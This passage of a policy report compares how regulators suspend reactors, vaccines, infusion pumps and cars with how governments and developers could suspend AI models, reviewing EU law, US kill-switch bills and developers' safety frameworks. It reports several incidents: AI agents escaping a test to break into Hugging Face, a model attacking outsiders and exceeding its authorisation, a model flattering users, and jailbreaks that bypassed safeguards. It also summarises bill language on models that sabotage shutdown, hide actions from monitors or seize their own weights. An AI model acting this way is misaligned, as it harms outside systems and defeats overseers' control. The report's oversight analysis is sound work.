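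On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel (GAO, 2004). Leakage from cracked nozzles had corroded the metal, but nobody was hurt.

According to ENR, a construction industry magazine, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the owner. The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and that the rest were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), the NRC defended itself by saying that staff had considered only the cracks and would have closed the plant at once if they had known about the hole.

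That defence is probably true, but the order they shelved would have required an inspection. The warning about cracks was correct, and the inspection also found a much worse problem that the warning had not predicted, a hole in the reactor's lid. The six-week delay probably made little difference to the size of the hole, since the auditors thought NRC should have noticed the build-up of corrosive acid years earlier, as CBS News reported. It mattered because the reactor kept running with the hole in its lid. When officials estimate the benefit of stopping a product to examine it, they usually count only the fault they already suspect.

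### Flaws that stayed in the steel

In June 2012 an inspection at the Belgian reactor Doel 3 found many flaws inside the wall of the reactor vessel, and three months later a similar inspection found fewer at Tihange 2, according to the International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015). Both reactors had run for about 30 years. Electrabel, the operator, argued that the flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes, small cracks that form when steel is made, and that they had not grown since.

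The Belgian regulator, FANC, required the operator, Electrabel, to justify restarting the reactors. Electrabel submitted its analysis in December 2012. In January 2013 FANC still had questions about the ultrasonic inspection method, the origin of the flaws, the properties of the steel and how the vessels would behave under severe loads (FANC 2013). It allowed both reactors to restart in May 2013, on condition that Electrabel did further work. One reason, quoted in FANC (2015), was that the flaws still looked like ordinary hydrogen flakes after 30 years of operation, which made significant growth unlikely.

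By 2015 both reactors were offline again over doubts about their vessels. Early that year critics publicly argued that hydrogen might be making the flaws grow after all. FANC commissioned a separate review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States. In November FANC let the reactors restart because Electrabel had shown that the flaws had no "unacceptable impact" (NucNet, 2015). A minority of FANC's expert board still doubted that the safety margins were adequate.

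The reactors still had the flaws both times they restarted, so Electrabel had to show that the vessels were safe despite them. FDA similarly brought Rotarix back after deciding that the pig virus did not matter. A developer could in principle get a suspended model restored the same way, by showing with better tests that the original finding was harmless. Fable 5 instead returned with a new classifier, so Commerce never had to say whether the old one had been good enough.

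### A pump and a Jeep

In the summer of 2015, two American regulators had to deal with products that someone might attack, a risk that differs from an earthquake because an attacker chooses the timing.

In 2015, FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch from Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, which delivers drugs into patients' veins, to other pumps as soon as possible. Billy Rios, an independent security researcher, had found that someone could take control of the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose, and Hospira confirmed it. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), a government security advisory, went out privately on 23 June and publicly in July, about ten days before FDA's recommendation. The American Hospital Association (2015) told its members that FDA knew of no injury and no unauthorised access in any hospital. According to BioPharma Dive, FDA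 had never before advised anyone to stop using a device because of a cybersecurity threat.

FDA set no test for the pump's return because Hospira was already retiring it. The company had announced the retirement in May 2013, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*, and by 2015 it had stopped making the pump for unrelated reasons. In the meantime, it offered hospitals a software update that closed the pump's access ports. Other Hospira pumps reportedly had similar flaws, and FDA warned about them in May 2015 without advising hospitals to stop using them, according to Baker Donelson's *FDA's Cybersecurity Alert Puts Medical Device Users on Notice* (2015). The most likely reason for the difference is that hospitals lost little by giving up a pump that was already being retired.

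The Jeep recall came faster. In a demonstration for a journalist, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wirelessly took control of a Jeep Cherokee on the road, including its brakes. They had already shared their research with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, so a patch existed (eWeek, *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*). The federal road safety agency received their report on 20 July, and the company filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July (NHTSA, 2015). *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that the company did so under government pressure. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real attacks or injuries.

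This was a recall in the car industry's sense, which usually means a free repair. In this report's terms it was a tighter safeguard, because the cars stayed in use. The company blocked the remote connection on the network side, which required nothing from owners, and then offered a software update for owners to install themselves or get from a dealer. After three months, 537,305 vehicles had been repaired, about 38% of the total. By July 2017 the figure was 1,397,612, or almost 99% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 2017).

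### How far a jailbreak resembles a hacked car

A demonstrated security flaw is the closest precedent to a jailbreak. In both cases an outsider makes the product on sale do something its maker meant to prevent, and nobody gets hurt unless someone with bad intentions does the same. The demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but how often it will happen depends on people, who can read about the flaw. The NRC could put rough odds on an earthquake, whereas publishing the details of a flaw changes the odds of an attack. That is one reason researchers tell the manufacturer first, as Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler and Amazon told Anthropic.

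Miller and Valasek's Jeep demonstration came much closer to harm, however, because someone who can work the brakes of a moving car needs only the intention to cause a crash. The published accounts of Amazon's work cover only the first step towards harm. After getting Fable 5 to describe a software flaw, an attacker would still have to build a working attack, find a target and get past its defences.

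A hospital wants its pump to be safe and will unplug it when FDA advises it to, but advice to a model's users would accomplish nothing against jailbreakers, who are users themselves and don't want the vulnerability fixed. Fixes can also reach a hosted model faster. Fiat Chrysler needed two years to reach nearly all the cars it recalled, whereas a new classifier covers every request as soon as the developer installs it. This speed favours patching over suspension, provided the patch works.

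Patches for models are less dependable than patches for pumps. Once Hospira's update closes an access port, a technician can confirm that attackers can't get in through it. A model accepts any text, so it has no such port to close. Anthropic's success rate for its new classifier covers only Amazon's technique, and a reworded request may get through more often. Ordinary software patches sometimes fail too, and researchers often find new flaws in patched products, but a programmer can usually locate the faulty code and correct it. A jailbreak, by contrast, often exposes an ability the developer wants to keep, such as Fable 5's skill at finding bugs.

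If a regulator required proof that no bypass remained, nobody could meet that condition. The 1979 orders required only a new analysis without the known error, and repairs where that analysis showed a problem. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak would be to block the reported technique and its obvious variants, then have someone outside the company try them on requests where a bypass would matter.

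Substitutes also matter because an attacker can switch to another AI model if one is suspended. If every Symbiq pump goes into storage, nobody can use one to overdose a patient, and flaws in other pumps endanger only the patients attached to them. Similarly, an attacker who wants to crash a particular Jeep has to hack that Jeep. But an attacker who wants to break into a bank can use any AI model that is good enough.

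## Which laws and bills let a government act on a test finding?

Most of the agencies that stopped pesticides, vaccines and reactors worked under statutes that specified when they could act. The European Union has such a law in force for AI models. The United States has the export rules that Commerce used against Fable 5 in June 2026 and several bills that Congress had not passed by late November. These laws and bills differ on whether a bad test result is enough to take a model offline or something has to happen outside a test first.

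### A concern raised by an evaluation

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, direct powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

A case could start under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and the developer must give them access. The AI Office can also open an evaluation without an alert.

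*Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, then lets the Commission make three kinds of request to a developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the developer to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation. It may ask for mitigation measures if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

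None of this requires that anyone has been harmed, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. If the AI Office reran AISI's supply-chain exercise on Astra with OpenAI's classifiers switched on, and attacks still got through, the result could support a request for mitigation. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 could not have supported one by itself, because the concern has to come from testing in an Article 92 evaluation, but it would have been a good reason to open an evaluation.

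The words "serious and substantiated concern" apply only to mitigation. Read literally, the text requires an evaluation and a well-founded concern before the Commission can ask for a mitigation such as a better filter, but requires neither before it can ask a developer to remove the model. This is probably unintended. A more sensible reading is that the Commission can use withdrawal to enforce both of its other powers. A developer that refuses to produce its documentation may have to withdraw its model even if nobody thinks the model is dangerous, so requiring a systemic risk in every case would have made little sense.

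When a model is withdrawn on grounds of danger, the word "necessary" probably sets the threshold. Withdrawal isn't necessary if a filter would fix the problem, and the Commission could hardly know whether a filter would work without evaluating the model. The European court's ruling in the Pfizer case, against acting on purely hypothetical risks, also supports this reading. But the reading is an inference from a short article, and the first developer forced to withdraw a model under that article will have good reason to dispute the reading in court.

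Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to carry out a "request" up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. The June dispute began with a shutdown, though it also ended with promises from the developer.

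The article has no emergency procedure. It sets no deadline for the dialogue and does not expressly let the Commission suspend a model while evaluators test it. Officials who thought an attack was days away would have to rely on the literal reading of the withdrawal power.

### An event outside a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down. The company would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, and the government would have no way to do so directly.

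Under the sponsor's text of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary may give such an order only after determining that "a covered incident has occurred". A covered incident is any of four things happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
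- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only one of the four items requires harm. The Secretary could find a covered incident if a customer's agent hid a single failed command from its monitoring software, even though nobody had lost anything. But the Secretary could not act on the result of AISI's supply-chain exercise on Astra, however many times AISI repeated it. The fourth item is also very broad, because people could describe many ordinary agent failures as pursuit of an unintended goal. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

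If a bad test result could shut down a product, developers would have a reason to test gently or not at all, which is a good argument for leaving tests out. But the bill goes further than this argument requires. Developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, but they would have no similar duty to report test results. Under this bill at least, a company could discover a serious danger in a model already on sale and tell no one.

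The sponsors seem to have wanted a wider power. Their announcement cited Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and presented the bill as a response to deployed models that go rogue or lack sufficient safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports Lieu's complaint that Commerce had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic. But his bill would probably not have covered the finding behind that order, because the finding came from a test, and a user who tricks a model into helping does not fit comfortably under any of the four headings unless deaths or heavy damage follow.

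The bill may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. The government could answer the first point, because the bill excludes red-teaming but defines it as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent loose on another company's servers has left any such environment. The developer could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence about tests that reach real systems.

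The bill's revenue threshold may create a bigger gap. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would miss nearly every new release. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. But the threshold is probably meant to exclude small companies, so a court might count everything a developer earns from models of that size. The Secretary could also fix the definition, because the bill requires an update by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

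Test results could matter in another part of the bill, which requires the Secretary to write rules that make developers keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or stop their models. The Secretary must consider including a graduated set of measures that applies "when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The measures range from limiting the model's speed, through disabling a capability, returning to an earlier version and suspending the model, to shutting it down. AISI's result would be a reasonable example of such evidence.

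The Secretary must consider this framework but could decide against it. If it became a rule, it might require developers to act on credible risks themselves, but the emergency power would still apply only after an incident. Developers would also need to be able to cut off any "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identify as risking an incident or breaking the model's terms of service. A jailbreak technique could be a use pattern, so this clause is probably the closest the bill comes to addressing a test finding about safeguards. It suggests blocking the technique while keeping the model available.

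A company that receives an emergency order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order, whereas an emergency pesticide suspension can lapse after 90 days. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

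As of 26 November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

### A danger that is imminent

Two other proposed federal laws would base action on how close a future danger is. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Commerce would also license independent organisations to assess how developers handle risks, which would give it a regular supply of findings to act on.

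Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supported the bill but criticised this standard on the day the bill was introduced. It wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The objection matters for test findings because a laboratory typically learns that a model can do something dangerous long before it learns of anyone who plans to use that capability.

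In October 2026 Politico revealed a more restrictive draft that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

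Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. According to Business Today, Commerce could not suspend the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to do so.

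This standard does not require that anyone has died, so a test finding could satisfy it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the aim was for a court to be able to block a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. A finding about only capabilities or only safeguards would therefore probably not be enough. It seems Amazon's report would not have been enough either without an independent evaluator's support.

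The 72-hour deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who found something alarming on the first day of a month-long review could apparently wait until the review was over.

#### What "imminent" would have to mean

A capability test can show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to build one. If "imminent" means that an attack is under way or in preparation, hardly any test finding would meet that standard, and officials would need intelligence about particular people before they could act.

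American courts have read "imminent" more loosely. In the aldrin case, serious harm only had to be substantially likely before the full hearings ended. Under that reading, a judge could weigh a test result together with the fact that criminals and hostile states are already trying to break into computer networks. A strong hacking result like Astra's on Zero Energy might then support a suspension if there were also a working way round the model's safeguards.

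Even the looser reading may not cover some of the worst dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts see a 2% chance that a released model will help someone kill 10,000 people within a year. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the draft's figure of 50, but a judge could easily find that a harm with a 2% chance of happening is not imminent. A law could avoid this by letting less likely harms count when they are much larger.

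#### Arguments over Anthropic's draft

Cimino defended the figures by noting that they come from existing California law, but he accepted that it was probably time to revisit them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack has shown how badly such high thresholds work, because it fell far below them and should still have had consequences. This is a good point about blocking a model but a weaker one about reporting, since Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

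Mowshowitz also objects to requiring a judge's approval before a takedown. He thinks the government needs to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick route to court for the developer. Cimino says Anthropic wants courts to act on dangerous models as fast as they can act on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that under the workplace safety law the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, which is nearly the procedure he wants.

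If the final bill allowed such orders, the two men's positions on timing would differ by only hours. The remaining disagreement would be over how much Commerce has to prove, and Cimino acknowledges that critics find the draft's burden of proof too high. Whatever the standard, going to a judge has a clear benefit because Commerce would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration, which Lutnick never had to do in June.

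Both sides see a risk that developers who choose and pay their own evaluators will look for lenient ones. Cimino says Anthropic is still working on ways to prevent this "evaluator shopping". Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz agrees that it is weaker overall, but considers it a big improvement that a court could also halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model.

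It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order. As reported, it bars every federal department, agency and officer except Commerce from suspending a model, and requires Commerce to go through a judge. But Cimino says the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Commerce could still send a developer a licensing letter without a judge, an evaluator or a threshold, and officials in a hurry would probably do that.

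The FRONTIER Act's prospects were also uncertain in the autumn. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later there was still no bill text.

### An emergency that a company won't contain

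California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in 2026 and doesn't let the state switch off a model, whatever a test finds. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The penalty for breaking the law is a fine, which the state's Attorney General enforces, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

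In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models. Their findings have limited force. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the organisations "make recommendations to address identified risks".

The same order led to proposals on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The testing would produce the evidence needed to suspend a model before it causes harm, but the announcement doesn't explain whether failing a test could count as an emergency.

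Two details suggest that the drafters mainly had incidents in mind. Newsom had asked his experts how to shut down dangerous models "before causing more harm", which implies that some harm has already happened. And according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. Requiring a refusal is sensible because it gives the company a chance to act first. By the government's account of what happened in June, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which would have met that requirement, but a model with a narrow jailbreak and no known misuse had not obviously gone awry.

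The proposals, which are not law, would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

States can also sue without a special AI law. In the week of the proposals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks its agents had already carried out. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against any further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Such an order would be meant to prevent new attacks, but it would also stop much of the work that reveals dangers before customers encounter them.

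### The triggers compared

The table is current as of late November 2026. Test evidence could be enough for a government to act under the EU law and the two "imminent" standards, though many findings would not meet the "imminent" requirement.

| Instrument | Trigger | Is a test finding enough? | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, mitigation (in force) | Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk, from an Article 92 evaluation | Yes | European Commission | EU courts; Article 93 sets no timetable |
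| EU AI Act, restriction, withdrawal or recall (in force) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Yes, though how strong it must be is unsettled | European Commission | EU courts; Article 93 sets no timetable |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (in committee) | A covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | No | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days, appeals court petition within 60 days; the order stays in force during reconsideration |
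| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (in committee) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Possibly | Commerce Secretary | Presumably ordinary court review of agency decisions |
| Anthropic's draft (unofficial) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Possibly, with an independent evaluator's assessment | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge decides before any suspension |
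| California SB 53 (in force) | Breach of the law's duties | No; the law has no shutdown power | Attorney General seeks a fine | Court |
| California proposals of 18 November (not law) | An emergency, apparently after a company refuses to contain its system | Unclear | State officials | Left to future legislation |

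## What have developers promised, and what have they done?

Unless a government steps in, the developer decides whether to suspend its own model. Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them (compared in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published the first in 2023. Its framework and OpenAI's matter most here because most of the findings above concern their models. Both companies wrote their rules mainly for the period before release, and they promise much less about models that customers already use.

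### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise that it would take down a released model if it could not make it safe. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised to assess existing models as well as new ones. If it could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and add stronger protections against misuse and theft, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. If it could not do this at once, it would use interim measures, such as blocking some responses or handing one subject over to a less capable model. If those were not enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will de-deploy the model". A weaker model would replace it until the protections were ready.

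That was a trigger for suspending a released model on test evidence alone, with a stated condition for its return. It also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, since the company's inability to show that the model was safe was enough to trigger suspension.

Anthropic expected to use this power rarely and would choose the adequate safeguard that disrupted customers least. The promise's thresholds covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that automates AI research. Hacking had no threshold, so Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not have triggered a withdrawal even if the promise had still been in force that June. Anthropic did commit to preparing for severe jailbreaks, including by restricting access in emergencies it could not handle any other way.

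Under its old policy, Anthropic judged a model's help with weapons against what an attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. This fixed baseline was useful because it kept a model from passing just because rival models had become dangerous too. A footnote weakened the rule by letting Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections.

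Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy's first version had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress.

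In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until it can make the argument too. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

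In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment", but it states no duty to withdraw a released model. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and explaining whether their benefits justify their risks. If a new test showed that a released Claude model could help with such weapons in an unexpected way, Anthropic's written duties would be to maintain its safeguards and account for the risk in a later report. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

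Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argues that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original if it had intended one.

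Anthropic's argument has some force for training, since a company that stops for months may fall behind. It is weaker for taking down a product for a few weeks while research continues. It is weakest when only one model has the dangerous ability. A suspension would do the most good then, because no rival poses the same danger and the suspension would remove it for a while. Anthropic could have kept its old promise for that case alone.

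The two remaining conditions are no longer remote. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. The promise to delay probably still doesn't apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close, and it can hardly have that while OpenAI is releasing models like GPT-6 Astra.

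Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's own policy now relies almost entirely on the company's willingness to hold back models it has already released.

### OpenAI's duty to look again

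OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" danger threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Whether this covers a model already on sale depends on what "deploy" means. OpenAI runs a hosted model again for every request, so one could argue that it deploys the model every day and must stop as soon as it finds that the model has reached the threshold. Most readers would probably take the rule to apply only at launch.

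OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, deals with released models more directly. For models subject to the EU AI Act, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", it will reassess those risks and update its report on the model "as appropriate". It may also run lighter tests when it suspects that a model's risks have changed, to see whether the model needs more safeguards. OpenAI therefore commits to reviewing a model's risks in some cases, but states no duty to suspend the model.

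OpenAI lists further training, new integrations and a serious incident as examples of what might undermine its reasoning. The list doesn't include a bad result from an outside laboratory, though OpenAI names external research as one source for its risk assessments.

Another clause in the framework could become a trigger for suspension. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". If it published those conditions at launch, people outside OpenAI could check later test results against them. For Astra, one condition might have been an evaluator getting the model to attack outsiders while the classifiers were on.

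Such results are likely to become more common. OpenAI announced in September that it would let outside organisations evaluate its models after public release as well as during development, according to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The evaluations can last months and may test both dangerous abilities and critical safeguards, on questions agreed with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise.

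### Models held back before release

In August 2026, Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's top danger level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it tightened its internal controls on the model, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

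That month it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, so the pause was a response to a real intrusion as well as to test scores.

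On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it began selling the model within days, with stronger safeguards. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it said had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It released that model only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI sold both models even though it had given them its highest rating for a dangerous ability.

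OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra differently, shelving its planned October public release in late September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a decision as holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The kind of problem found may explain the difference. If the danger is that criminals will use a model's hacking skills, the developer can filter their requests and sell the full version only to people it has checked. A model that strays beyond its instructions does so for honest customers too, and their requests contain nothing to block. The developer would have to watch what the model does and judge each action against what the customer authorised. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, but it evidently did not think monitoring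 was enough for GPT-6.1.

The original Astra complicates this explanation, because OpenAI released it despite knowing that it had a related fault. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported that the model had attacked outsiders in AISI's supply-chain exercise. Perhaps GPT-6.1 failed on more ordinary work, whereas AISI had set Astra a nearly impossible task. OpenAI may also have become more cautious during September. Outsiders can't tell which without the test results for GPT-6.1.

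### Models already on sale

Among the cases here, OpenAI came closest to removing a released model by choice when it reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025, after users complained that the new version flattered them excessively. OpenAI could restore the previous version, so customers still had a working product. Flattery is also easy to see in ordinary conversation, so OpenAI didn't have to infer from a simulation what its users would encounter, as it would with most hacking tests.

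Astra was already on sale when AISI published its results. OpenAI already knew of the behaviour, so it could argue under its own framework that nothing had undermined its decision to release. A critic could reply that AISI's rate was more than twice the one in the system card, which might count as a material change. In the November post, OpenAI names two measures for slowing down, pausing internal training and holding back unreleased models, but neither affects a model that customers already have.

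Anthropic left Fable 5 on sale after learning of Amazon's bypass and switched it off only when the government ordered it to. No developer in these cases suspended a released model on its own initiative because of a test.

The contrast with GPT-6.1 suggests that developers act on tests more readily before release than after it, but a few cases from two companies are weak evidence. The public record is probably also skewed. A company has reasons to announce that it is holding a model back, since this makes it look careful, but few reasons to announce a worrying result that it decided to accept. It can also quietly tighten the filters on a released model, so some responses to findings made after release may never become public.

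### Why a model is harder to stop once it is on sale

The burden of proof is part of the explanation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI must satisfy itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the model stays on sale unless somebody gives OpenAI reasonable grounds to think its earlier judgement was wrong. An inconclusive test can therefore stop a launch but leave a released model on sale, even if money plays no part in the decision. Anthropic's old policy avoided this by applying one standard to new and existing models.

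Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warn that the demands of being a public company may impair decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests.

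Those warnings concern delays. Suspending a model already on sale should be even harder, because the company would lose existing revenue and investors would see the loss at once. But Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, eleven days after its listing, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a pause, at least before release.

Developers also have a better reason than revenue to hesitate, because a sudden shutdown is sure to hurt customers who have built on the model, while the danger it prevents may never occur. This is a good reason to keep an older model ready as a substitute, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o and as Anthropic planned to under its old policy, but a poor reason to leave a dangerous model running when a substitute exists.

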